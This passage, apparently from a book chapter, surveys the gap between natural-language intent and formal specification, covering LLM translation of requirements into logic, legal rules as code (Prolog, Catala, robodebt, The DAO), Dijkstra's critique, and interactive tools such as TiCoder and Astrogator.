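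Liu and colleagues tested Monty on 541 translation tasks for Java code. In the main set of 416, the model GPT-oss was right on the first attempt in 85.3% of cases, and Monty raised this to 89.7%. On a subset of 96 tasks, GPT-5.5 was right the first time in 88.5% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 90.6%. These figures may be too high, because a language model had written the English sentences from the correct formulas. On 39 sentences written by a person, GPT-oss was right in 74.4% of cases alone and 84.6% with Monty.

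The experiment gives little evidence of how well the questions work with real programmers. A program with the correct formula answered them, but programmers may not know the answer or may never have thought about the case. With GPT-oss, the questions also came up in only 9 of the 416 main tasks.

GPT-oss and Monty did much worse on 66 deliberately false statements about the code. GPT-oss translated 54.5% of them correctly on the first attempt, and Monty 57.6%. Liu and colleagues think that language models tend to write formulas that look true. That tendency would help with the misprint in the Erdős problem, but it is a drawback for a programmer looking for bugs.

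### Sixty-four requirements for a dialysis machine

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, looked for ambiguity in 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each requirement five times and treated disagreement between the translations as a sign of possible ambiguity. A solver found that the translations of 12 requirements were not all equivalent.

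Two of these set limits on the amount of air in the blood line. The limit was 0.2 mL for a flow of "0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which limit applied at exactly 200. The solver found this case, and the model rewrote the requirements so that 0.2 mL applied. It rewrote the other ten similarly, using the cases where its translations differed.

Hall and Eiers report that agreement between pairs of translations rose from 44.0% to 100%. It isn't clear which pairs the first figure covers. The translations of 52 requirements already agreed completely, so agreement across all 64 must have been at least 81%. The paper also lists 14 different readings of one requirement, although five translations can give at most five readings.

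The figure of 100% shows that the model translated its own rewritten requirements consistently, but not that those requirements kept their original meaning. Some of the changes look substantial. One requirement was for a pump to deliver an anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The new version requires exactly the set rate and omits the set volume. Under another, the blood pump could not be started once someone had confirmed that the dialyzer was empty. The new version adds that the pump can't be kept running either.

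Checking the requirements for contradictions would not reveal such changes. In a separate experiment, Hall and Eiers put a plausible mistake into each requirement in turn. One mistake reversed the rule that the machine must disconnect the dialyzer and sound an alarm if the dialysis fluid falls below 33°C. None of the 64 altered sets contained a contradiction. Comparing the altered formulas with the originals exposed 63 of the mistakes, but this comparison works only if the originals are right.

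Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they didn't directly measure whether the formulas match the original intent, and they leave the rewritten requirements for a person to review. The reviewer would need to know whether anyone uses the pump's set volume, because the translations agree perfectly without it.

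## Legal rules written as code

Legislators can't list most of the situations a law will apply to, as engineers can for the situations a dialysis machine will be used in, because the law may have to guide people for decades in cases nobody foresaw. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed this problem in 1958 using a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes.

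Some of these are borderline cases, which any vague word has. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a different problem, which he called open texture. It can be clear whether a word applies in every case people have met, yet unclear in a new one. Chemists know what gold is, but if someone found a substance that passed every test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation, nothing in the past use of "gold" would settle whether the word applied. Waismann thought that more accurate rules could cure vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a new case might differ from the old ones.

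In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart added that legislators, besides not knowing the future, haven't decided what they want in cases they haven't imagined. A council that bans vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have considered how much quiet it would give up so that a child could drive an electric toy car. The council would still have to decide this even if it had a better definition of "vehicle".

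A program that enforces a ban on vehicles in a park needs a definition of "vehicle". If the council defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor that carries a person, the program will ban motorized wheelchairs and allow delivery drones, even if the council had never heard of drones. A park keeper who sees a drone for the first time can at least notice that the rule was not written with drones in mind.

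### Wording and purpose

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied to Hart that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule forbids the memorial.

Psychologists can test how much people care about each by varying wording and purpose separately. For the park rule, if its purpose is to keep walkers safe, the four combinations could be:

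| Case | Breaks the wording | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Racing a car through the park | Yes | Yes |
| Putting the truck on a pedestal | Yes | No |
| Galloping a horse along a crowded path | No | Yes |
| Pushing a pram | No | No |

Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) used this kind of design in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. A rule's wording and its purpose both influenced whether participants thought someone had broken it, but wording had more influence. Purpose counted for more when the conditions encouraged a spontaneous judgement, and wording counted for more when they encouraged analysis.

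Hannikainen and colleagues' *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (2022) reports studies with 5,794 participants in total, including a survey experiment in 15 countries. Participants again relied more on a rule's wording than on its purpose, although the influence of wording varied between countries and was stronger among legal experts. In a further experiment, pairs of participants had to reach the same verdict without communicating. When they had an incentive to match, they kept closer to the literal meaning. People who disagree about what a rule is for can still expect each other to know what it says, which is a good reason to write rules down precisely, although precise wording would not help the patriots who want to mount a truck as a war memorial in a park that bans vehicles.

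### A statute in Prolog

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated a large part of a real statute into logic. They used a form of Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and of rules such as "A if B and C". The Act defines who is a British citizen. Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent is a citizen or is settled in the country. In the notation used here, with d for the date of birth:

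(11) ∀x ∀d ((BornInUK(x, d) ∧ d ≥ 1 January 1983 ∧ ∃z (Parent(z, x) ∧ (Citizen(z, d) ∨ Settled(z, d)))) → Citizen(x, d))

The program works backwards from a question. To find out whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984, it looks for a rule with that conclusion, then tries to prove each of the rule's conditions, prompting the user for any missing facts. In the published example, Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983. On the day before the Act took effect, his father, William, held the older citizenship of the United Kingdom and Colonies, with a right to live in Britain. Another section of the Act made such people British citizens, so Peter was a citizen too. The program can list the rules it used to reach this answer.

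The team repeatedly had to revise earlier rules as it worked through later sections. Section 1(3) lets some people register as citizens if they are not already citizens under section 1(1) or 1(2), so the program had to record how and when each person acquired citizenship. Every rule that mentioned a parent also needed a date, because under the Act as it then stood, a man was the father only of his legitimate children, but a child could become legitimate if the parents married later.

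### What the translation exposed

The Act does not state when a person covered by section 1(1) becomes a citizen. Sergot and colleagues assumed this happens at birth. They found a more serious gap in section 1(2), which covers newborn babies found abandoned in the country. Unless someone shows otherwise, the law treats such a baby as having been born there to a parent who qualifies. If the parents are later identified and neither of them qualified, the baby's citizenship no longer has a basis, but the Act made no provision for withdrawing it.

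The same section shows how an apparently faithful translation can reverse a law. Prolog treats "not Q" as true if every attempt to prove Q fails. This works well for exceptions, because a person normally counts as unexceptional until someone shows that an exception applies. But the condition for an abandoned baby contains two negations: it must not be shown that the baby's parents did not qualify. If the program handles both negations in Prolog's usual way, it reasons as follows:

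1. Nobody knows who the parents are, so the program cannot prove that either of them qualified.
2. It therefore concludes that they did not qualify.
3. This counts as showing that they did not qualify, so the baby is not a citizen.

The section was meant to give such a baby citizenship. The team fixed the rule so that it rejects the baby's claim only if someone identifies both parents and establishes that neither was a citizen or settled in the country.

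Another difficult phrase concerned people who would have become citizens "but for" having died. The team replaced it with separate rules for people who were alive when the Act took effect and people who had died before then. They report that the main difficulty was working out what the drafter intended, rather than expressing it in logic.

The program had to leave some terms to human judgement because the Act does not define "good character", "reasonable excuse" or "sufficient knowledge of English". It could give qualified answers, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. It treats official discretion similarly. One section lets the Secretary of State extend a twelve-month limit to six years in special circumstances, so the program has a second rule for the longer limit, which applies only if the Secretary of State has decided that it should.

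Sergot and colleagues found less imprecision and ambiguity than they had expected, and could usually tell which reading was intended without much difficulty. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. The complete translation had about 500 rules, but the team tested it on only a limited number of cases. They acknowledged that there is no rigorous way to justify the rules themselves.

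### Objections from lawyers

In 1986, Leith wrote that the team had a "muddled view of the legal process". He returns to the dispute in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010), where he argues that law develops through confrontation. When enough money is at stake, each side argues for its own interpretation of the same words. He and John Morison interviewed barristers, who valued knowing procedure more than knowing the statutes. One of them thought that almost every case depended on the judge. Leith finds it ludicrous to imagine two people in court, each waving a printout in their own favour.

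This is a good objection to replacing barristers with programs, but Sergot and colleagues had claimed much less. They wrote that they wanted to apply rules mechanically to individual cases and had not addressed the harder problem of simulating legal reasoning. Barristers also see a biased sample of cases, because people whose entitlement is obvious rarely need one. However, the interviews do count against a much more ambitious claim that Leith quotes. In 1980 Robert Kowalski, one of the team, said that predicate logic is the only suitable language for representing information.

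Leith's complaint about the word "if" is less convincing. He points out that logicians consider "if … then" a misleading reading of their symbol. Frege had acknowledged this about his own sign. But the Prolog program uses a rule only to draw its conclusion once the conditions are established, so the difference matters little here.

The legal scholar Robert Moles objected to writing legal rules as code at all. Bench-Capon (1994), who favours logic programming, summarizes Moles's objection as "Law is not rules", so any translation into rules will misrepresent the law.

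In *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990), Kowalski and Sergot respond to such doubts by suggesting that a program with one fixed interpretation can help with routine administration. They say a program used to advise citizens or test proposed legislation should include several interpretations, even if they conflict. They thus concede part of Leith's point. An office that handles thousands of applications needs one interpretation to treat people alike, but rejected applicants need to know that the rules can be interpreted differently.

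### Several coders, one statute

Comparing several people's translations of the same legal text can show how differently they read it. In late 2020, Australian researchers had three legally trained assistants translate parts of Australia's Copyright Act into a formal language for obligations, permissions and exceptions. In the first week, the assistants worked alone on four sections that allow fair use of a work for purposes such as research, criticism and news reporting. They then spent two hours agreeing on names for the main legal terms before starting on three other sections in the second week.

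The researchers measured how many terms and rules each pair of assistants shared. They then tidied the files, for example by making the spelling and tense of names consistent, and measured again.

| Shared by a pair of coders, on average | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.9% | 38.7% |

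Some of the differences were only stylistic. "C if A or B" has the same consequences as the two rules "C if A" and "C if B", but a program that compares text counts them as different. Other differences could affect the law's meaning. One assistant treated "research or study" as a single term, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately. Another section lists matters that "shall" be considered in deciding whether a use is fair, but one of the three assistants left out that obligation.

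The experiment had only three coders and used different sections each week, so it can't show how much the meeting helped. The figures also don't show how often the versions would have given different results in an actual case. Researchers would have to run different programs on the same facts to measure that.

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay and colleagues recorded a car's speed during a commute of about an hour and asked 52 programmers to write software that would issue speeding tickets. The results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every reading above the limit, even though the law and the data were both numerical. A speed limit doesn't specify whether a driver who stays above it for a minute has committed one offence or sixty. Programmers given a detailed specification reviewed by lawyers agreed more closely, but not completely.

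In *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher and colleagues watched fifteen teams turn an American bankruptcy statute into software. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six also included legal experts. Even the teams with legal experts mostly produced tools that gave incorrect legal advice, often by applying too harsh a standard, and the participants did not notice the errors.

Language models can now draft the code. In *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), researchers at Georgetown University had models turn rules for American public benefits into structured rules and software. The results were mixed, and people had to check them. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) combined models with a logic program to calculate American income tax. This worked much better when a logical version of the statute was already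 available and the model had to translate only the facts of each case. Newer models may well do better, but the fifteen teams' problem remains if nobody recognizes a wrong interpretation.

### Code that calculates taxes and benefits

An error in a program can affect everyone it covers. Australia's "robodebt" system, which looked for welfare overpayments, spread each recipient's yearly income evenly across the year, although entitlement depended on what they had earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits, averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the system treated her as having had income while she was unemployed. The government raised hundreds of thousands of incorrect debts, which led to a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

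Catala, a French programming language for tax and benefit rules, is designed to make such mistakes easier to find. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko presented it in 2021. Lawyers and programmers work through a statute together and place the code for each article directly below its text. If the article changes, they can see which code to revise.

Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another, and Catala lets programmers do the same. American tax law, for example, exempts up to $250,000 of the gain when someone sells their main home. A separate paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples. In Catala, the second figure is an exception to the first, and the program chooses between them as follows:

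1. If exactly one exception applies, use its result.
2. If two or more exceptions apply and none has priority, stop and report a conflict.
3. If no exception applies, use the general rule.

Step 2 is useful because it shows that a lawyer needs to decide which exception applies. An ordinary program might use whichever one the programmer had written first, without revealing that there was a choice.

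When Catala's designers translated French family benefits law, they found a bug in the official program. France's tax authority has since worked with them on modernizing its income-tax calculation, which uses a special language dating from 1990. Benefit and tax rules suit code better than most laws do because they already describe a calculation. But they still contain terms that need interpretation. For example, an official has to decide whether a child is in a parent's care before the calculation starts.

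### The DAO

If benefits software contradicts the statute, a court can enforce the statute. The founders of The DAO, an investment fund launched in 2016, tried to ensure that no text could overrule its code. The fund was a smart contract, a program that holds money and pays it out according to its own rules. It ran on Ethereum, a network of computers that keep a shared record of transactions in a currency called ether. Investors put in ether worth about $150 million. They could vote on which projects to fund and could withdraw their share if they wanted to leave.

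In simplified form, the contract handled a withdrawal in three steps:

1. Look up the investor's balance.
2. Send the investor that amount.
3. Set the balance to zero.

The recipient could be another program, which would start running as soon as the money arrived. An attacker wrote one that immediately requested another withdrawal. The contract had not yet reached step 3, so it still had the full balance on record and paid again. An investor with 10 ether could collect 200 by making the request twenty times before the contract updated the balance. Reversing steps 2 and 3 would have prevented this.

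On 17 June 2016 the attacker withdrew about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. The contract's rules kept this money in a separate fund for several weeks, which gave people time to argue about what to do.

Some people thought the code should be binding. Under the DAO's published terms, no other document could add obligations to those in the code. The attacker supposedly wrote an anonymous letter describing the withdrawals as legitimate use of a feature, though nobody confirmed who wrote it. Many people with no sympathy for the attacker also opposed a reversal, because they valued Ethereum as a system in which nobody could undo a transaction.

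Others thought that the investors' intention should bind. Investors had understood that each could take out their own share, and the code was an attempt to implement this. On this view, the contract was too permissive. This seems the better account of what they had agreed to, because if the code had been the whole agreement, nobody could have called the order of the steps a mistake. But it doesn't follow that Ethereum's users were entitled to reverse the withdrawal, since people who had never invested in The DAO also relied on the record staying unchanged.

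No rule in the code could settle this, so the people who ran the network had to choose. On 20 July 2016, most of them switched to a new version of the record that moved the money to a contract where investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and kept using the old record, which became a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, in which the attacker's withdrawal still stands.

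## Asking a machine for a program or an image

The founders of The DAO could read the code they had agreed to follow, but someone who asks a language model for a program may never look at the result, a way of working that the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy named "vibe coding" in 2025. Lahiri illustrates the risk with a request to "remove duplicates" from a list of whole numbers. If the list is 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the request could mean keeping one copy of the 2, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every 2, which gives 1, 3, 4.

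An instruction to remove duplicates from a list can mean two things. Someone tidying a mailing list wants to keep one copy of each address. But in an auction won by the lowest bid that nobody else has made, if two people bid 2, the organizer has to discard both bids. Language models typically keep one copy. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) reports that GPT-4 misread a task from a well-known collection of programming exercises that required discarding both.

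Lahiri uses the term "intent gap" for the distance between what a user means and what a program does. The gap is much older than AI, but models write code faster than people can review it, and their mistakes tend to look plausible.

### Dijkstra's objection

Since the first computers, some people have hoped to give them instructions in ordinary language. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979) argued that they were wrong to blame formal notation for the difficulty of programming. Two parties who share a task also have to spend effort on communicating, so moving work from the person to the machine can leave both with more to do. A machine that accepts any English sentence has to work out what the user meant, and the user then has to check whether it succeeded.

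Dijkstra valued formal notation mainly because it exposes nonsense. He thought ordinary language felt natural because it made it easy to say things "the nonsense of which is not obvious". Early machine code had almost no redundancy, so a slip could easily produce another valid instruction, just as a slip in Wilkins's language could easily produce another valid word. Later programming languages turned many slips into error messages. Python, for example, gives an error if a program tries to add the number 5 to the word "Ann".

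He also claimed that Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, and that good symbols let schoolchildren do what once took genius. The first claim is very rough history, since Euclid proved in words that there are infinitely many primes. The second is more modest and fits the earlier comparison of Arabic and Roman numerals.

Many people now think language models have made such objections obsolete. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, told an audience in London that there was a new programming language called "human", and that people could program a computer by asking it nicely. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) quote him in *Position* as an example of the view they reject, that natural language could entirely replace programming languages.

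Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to make as to use. They did take decades to make, but people with no training now use them every day. His argument about nonsense has held up better. Both programs for removing duplicates are valid, so neither produces an error message. The model still writes its answer in a formal language, but the user may not notice the choice between the two programs after only typing the request, whereas a programmer writing the code by hand probably would have.

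### What a request leaves unsaid

Wagner and colleagues apply the two kinds of underspecification to requests. Someone who asks for a web page with "professional styling" relies on the machine to infer the details, and would be annoyed by flashing text. A request for any reasonable colour scheme lets the machine choose, so either blue or green will do.

Some cases are less clear. A manager who tells an engineer to "handle the deployment" has no opinion about most of the steps but would object to a careless step. Some users discover a preference only when they see a result they dislike. In both cases, Wagner and colleagues count the details as left to inference, because the person asking would reject some of the possible results.

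A request often doesn't show which unstated details matter to the user. "Remove duplicates" doesn't specify the order of the result, for example. One user may not care about the order, while another needs a list of dates to stay in sequence. A model that receives the same two words from both has to guess whether the order matters and which order the user would want.

### When English stops being shorter

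Wagner and colleagues also try to calculate how demanding a task must be before a formal language becomes more efficient than a natural one. They measure efficiency by length in bits, using four quantities:

- H(Y) is the entropy of Y, the complete output that the user has in mind, such as a finished image.
- Task specificity, σ, is the least information about Y that the result must carry to be acceptable. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outputs. If 32 of them are acceptable, σ is log₂(1,024/32) = 5 bits. If only one is, σ is 10 bits.
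- The translation gap, Δ, is the extra length that comes from describing one kind of output in a language that has to serve for every subject.
- Redundancy, R, is how much longer the formal description is than H(Y).

Suppose a paint shop sells four colours equally often, so the best code for its orders uses 2 bits for each colour. In everyday talk, red comes up half the time, blue a quarter and the other two an eighth each, so the best code for everyday talk uses 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. With that code, the shop's orders would take 2.25 bits each on average, so the translation gap Δ is 0.25 bits.

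In this model, a formal description always specifies the whole output and has length H(Y) + R. A description in English can leave things out, but Wagner and colleagues argue that it needs at least σ + Δ bits. English can therefore be shorter only if σ is below the threshold

σ* = H(Y) + R − Δ.

For example, let H(Y) be 1,000 bits, R 100 and Δ 300. The threshold is then 800 bits.

| Task specificity | English needs at least | Formal description |
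|---|---|---|
| 500 bits | 800 bits | 1,100 bits |
| 900 bits | 1,200 bits | 1,100 bits |

The task that needs 500 bits might be a bar chart of last year's sales in any style, and the one that needs 900 might be the same chart with every colour, font and margin matching a company's template.

### Weaknesses of the threshold

Length is a poor measure of effort. A novice may need weeks to learn enough of a programming language to write ten lines. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that such effort could raise the threshold, but say it should not eliminate the threshold. In the example, it easily could. No task can need more than 1,000 bits, because that is enough to identify the complete output. If using the formal language takes a person as much effort as another 300 bits, the threshold rises to 1,100 and no task reaches it. A professional who already knows the language would have a lower threshold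 than a beginner.

The theorem also gives only the minimum number of bits needed in English. The task that needs 500 bits could take 2,000 in practice, because people repeat themselves and often need several attempts. The theorem can therefore show that English has no advantage above the threshold, but not that it has one below it. Wagner and colleagues recognize this and say only that natural language "can be" more efficient there.

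The proof seems flawed because it adds all of Δ, the extra length of a complete description in English, to the length of a partial description. If any image will do, σ is 0 and no description is needed, yet the formula still requires at least 300 bits of English. If the gap instead grew in proportion to the amount described, so that each bit of information took 1.3 bits of English, the threshold would be 1,100/1.3, or about 846 bits. The argument is safer for complete descriptions, which in this example take 1,300 bits in English and 1,100 in the formal language.

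The "formal language" in the theorem is the finished product, such as a program's code or an image's pixels. But formal languages can leave details open too. A formula can require a list to be in ascending order without specifying how a program should sort it. The theorem compares asking for a program with writing the program, and has little bearing on writing a formal specification and letting a model write the program from it.

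Wagner and colleagues illustrate their point with a small colour image of 250 by 250 pixels. There are 2^1,500,000 such images. Singling out one of them with an alphabet of 32 characters, at 5 bits each, would take 300,000 characters, about as many as in a novel. They note that people want only a tiny fraction of these images. But the uncompressed image file is just as large as that text, at 1.5 million bits. The image is easier to produce because a camera or a pencil can make it without anyone composing a text. The example is a good argument for drawing a picture instead of describing it, and it supports their advice to combine the two, for instance by sketching the layout and describing the style in words.

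### Image prompts that grow longer

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023), in *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, studied what people do when an image generator doesn't give them what they want. They collected prompts that people had sent to the generator Midjourney between January and March 2023. After removing unsuitable ones, they grouped the remaining 169,620 into 107,051 threads, each apparently aimed at a single image. They treated a request to enlarge an image as a sign that the user was satisfied with it.

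Satisfied users had written slightly longer prompts, averaging 16.7 words compared with 14.8. In the 645 threads with ten or more prompts, the prompts tended to grow longer with each attempt. In one thread, "boy" became "young man 18 age". The wording also became more predictable to a language model. Users added more "magic words", such as "8K" and "highly detailed", that other users recommended but that add little to the description of a scene.

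When one person repeatedly describes the same pictures to another, the descriptions become much shorter because the two settle on names for the pictures. Midjourney did not learn from the exchange, so only the user could adapt. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs that users added details they had left out and imitated the kind of language that worked. They warn against carelessly using such prompts to train new models, since the prompts may reflect the language that suited the old model more than the way people naturally express themselves.

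Wagner and colleagues cite these trends as direct support for their framework. The trends fit the idea that people need more words as they become more particular, but they don't test the threshold, because nobody measured how much work it would have taken to draw the same images. The long threads made up only 0.6% of the total and probably came from users who were unusually persistent or hard to please. Image generators have changed a great deal since early 2023, so the magic words may matter less now.

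### From a single test to a full specification

For programs, there are many options between an English request and finished code. Lahiri arranges them in order of how much of the user's intention they can express:

| Kind of specification | What it does | How a computer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Gives the right output for one input | Runs the program on that input |
| Code contract | States a condition on the output | Checks the condition whenever the program runs |
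| Logical contract | States a condition in a richer language, with quantifiers | Tries to prove that the program meets it for every input |
| Domain-specific language | Describes the whole program in a notation for one field | Generates the program from the description |

A test for the auction organizer's version of "remove duplicates" would require the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 to give 1, 3, 4. This rules out the other reading with a single example, but a program could pass the test and fail on another list. A contract covers every list. The one that Lahiri gives amounts to the formula

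(12) ∀x (InResult(x) ↔ OccursOnce(x)),

where ↔ means "if and only if" and OccursOnce(x) means that x occurs exactly once in the original list. Formula (12) expresses the intended reading and rejects 1, 2, 3, 4. But it also admits 1, 1, 3, 4, because it doesn't limit how often a number may appear in the result. A specification for removing duplicates therefore allows a result with duplicates, and it allows any order as well.

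The "common elements" specification described earlier is too permissive in the same way, since an empty list satisfies it. Altering correct outputs exposed this flaw, and the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects gives it a score. For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct result is [4, 5], but the specification also accepted [4] and [5]. Lahiri reports a score of 0.6.

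The method exposed a similar fault in a specification for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. The specification required only that no difference exceed the result, so for the numbers 2 and 5 it would accept 1,000 as well as the correct answer, 3. The tests also had mistakes, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125 because someone had miscopied it.

Specifications with gaps can still be useful. In one experiment that Lahiri describes, language models wrote contracts for a collection of real bugs in large Java projects, and these contracts caught one bug in eight. A system called 3DGen produces specifications complete enough to generate code from. It has translated written descriptions of 20 standard network formats into a specialized formal language, from which another tool generates code that reads data in those formats. The approach suits these formats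 because they already have detailed written standards, unlike a request typed in a few seconds.

### Asking about examples

TiCoder, a system first described in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), uses tests to find out which reading a user intends:

1. A language model writes several programs for the request, and several tests.
2. TiCoder runs every program on every test.
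3. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the output in that test is right.
4. It discards the programs that conflict with the answer, then asks about another test or shows the user the remaining programs.

Suppose the model writes five programs for "remove duplicates", of which three keep one copy of each number and two drop every number that appears more than once. On the list 1, 2, 3, all five give the same result, so a question about it would be useless. On 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, three programs give 1, 2, 3, 4 and two give 1, 3, 4. TiCoder scores a test by dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger, which gives 0 for the first list and 2/3 for the second. It therefore shows the auction organizer the second list and has her judge whether 1, 2, 3, 4 is the right result. If she says no, TiCoder discards the three programs that gave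 it, and she doesn't have to read any code. But if all five programs had kept one copy, no test would have distinguished them.

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested the system with 15 programmers, nine of them academics. Each participant did three short exercises, each with a different version of the assistant. Each exercise started with one correct program and four faulty ones that GPT-3.5 had written, and participants had to identify the correct one.

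| Version | Correct evaluations | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 40% | 328 seconds |
| User says whether a proposed output is right | 84% | 284 seconds |
| User supplies the output | 64% | 254 seconds |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not. Participants reported less mental effort with both kinds of question. The 84% can't be a simple count, because each of the 15 people used each version once. It presumably comes from the statistical model the researchers used to allow for differences between people and exercises.

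The researchers had chosen tests that would each expose one or two of the faulty programs. The study therefore shows how much good questions help, but not how often a model comes up with them. To investigate that, Fakhoury and colleagues ran TiCoder on 427 short exercises and used the known solutions to answer its questions. GPT-4's first program was right 67% of the time without questions, about 82% after one question and 84% after five. The results would be worse with real users, who sometimes give wrong answers.

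One exercise in the study asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who was asked whether 0 was right said yes, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users must be able to skip a question.

These early results come from models several generations old and exercises of a few lines. A current model would make fewer mistakes on such exercises. The study doesn't show whether a few questions would help someone who has asked for a whole accounting system, where the programs could differ in thousands of ways.

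### Asking in words

A system can also ask about the request itself. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, give the example of a user who asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". In SQL, the standard language for databases, the request could become either of these conditions:

```sql
(genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20
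genre = 'Horror' OR (genre = 'Thriller' AND budget = 20)
```

A horror film that cost 5 million meets the second condition but not the first. The system could ask, "Does the budget apply to both genres?" One answer would show which condition the user meant, but the user has to wait for the question and reply to it.

Whether a clarifying question is worthwhile depends on how much trouble a mistake would cause. If answering the question takes 10 seconds and noticing and correcting a wrong guess takes five minutes, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above one in thirty. If the program were going to delete files, asking would be worthwhile at an even lower chance. But a model can apply this rule only if it can estimate well how likely its guess is to be wrong and whether the user cares. Wagner and colleagues list the balance between assuming and asking as an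 open question.

Saparina and Lapata avoid the extra exchange by having the model list the possible readings in a single reply, each with its own answer. They trained a small model to do this using two rewards. For an ambiguous request, the reward was the share of the valid answers it found, so a model that gave only one of the two film queries would score 1/2. For a clear request, the reward was the share of its answers that were right, so a model that added an unnecessary second reading would also score 1/2. The trained model found more of the valid answers than the methods they compared it with.

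The list holds at most five readings, and Saparina and Lapata think questions may work better for requests with more. A list also helps only if each description matches its query. Human judges found that the descriptions did explain the answers, but a user who can't read SQL has to trust that a description such as "the budget applies to both genres" matches the code beside it.

### Formal queries in near-English

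If users could read the formal text themselves, they wouldn't have to rely on a separate description of it. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal language meant for users to read. The paper's system, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for managing many remote computers from a central one.

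The researchers give the example "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b". This could mean making a second copy on the remote computer, copying the file from the controller to the remote computer, or copying it in the other direction. The researchers meant the first, but all six language models they tried wrote code only for the second. A system that looks for ambiguity by comparing different models' answers would have missed it, because the models all agreed.

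Astrogator's queries make the location explicit, as in `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`. The language has fixed rules, so the query has only one reading, but it looks enough like English for a user to notice that "remote" should have been "controller". The language also hides technical details that a user might get wrong. Someone who wants the Python package numpy can write "numpy", and the system looks up the name that each operating system uses.

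A verifier then compares the query with the program that a language model has written from the user's request. On 21 tasks, it confirmed correct programs in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%. These figures don't measure how well people without programming experience understand the queries. Some queries are easy to read, but others contain expressions such as glob="*.war", which would puzzle someone who has never used a command line.

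Councilman and colleagues did not build the step that turns the user's English into a query, though they expect language models to be able to do it. The user would then have to check the query, because the verifier can't detect a mistranslation.

### Why only the user can confirm the result

A program can satisfy a correct query and still not be what the user wanted. Councilman and colleagues represent the user's intention as the set of all programs she would accept. A query usually allows more programs than that, because it leaves details out. If she asks for a copy of some files stored with the tool git, one program may assume that git is already installed, while another installs it first. The first fails if git is missing, and the second needs administrator rights that she may not want to give. Astrogator can identify such assumptions, and the researchers envisage showing them to the user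 for approval.

No program can make this last check for her, because it would need a more complete record of what she wants than her request and the query, and no such record exists outside her head.

Users are the best judges of what they want, but they can still be wrong about what follows from it. TiCoder's study shows only part of this difficulty, because the participants worked from descriptions the researchers gave them. Those who answered 3 instead of 0 had misapplied someone else's description. If a user gives the same answer about her own program, she may have made a mistake, or she may want the first gap after the numbers begin, and TiCoder can't distinguish the two. A user who hasn't yet formed a preference can't confirm anything until she sees a result.

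She also needs to see a result that would reveal an error. Suppose the auction organizer tests her program on the bids 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 and looks only at the winner. The lowest bid that nobody else has made is 1. A program that wrongly keeps one copy of each repeated bid also picks 1, so she approves it. She would see the error with the bids 1, 1, 3, 4, because the program would still pick 1 when the winner should be 3.

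## Giving an AI system its goals: reward functions and written principles

The auction organizer can try her program on a few lists and correct it, but people who train an AI system to act on its own have to convey what they want in situations nobody has tried. One way is to write a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing the system might do. A robot can use this function to plan by choosing the route with the highest number. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts a model so that behaviour with high numbers becomes more likely.

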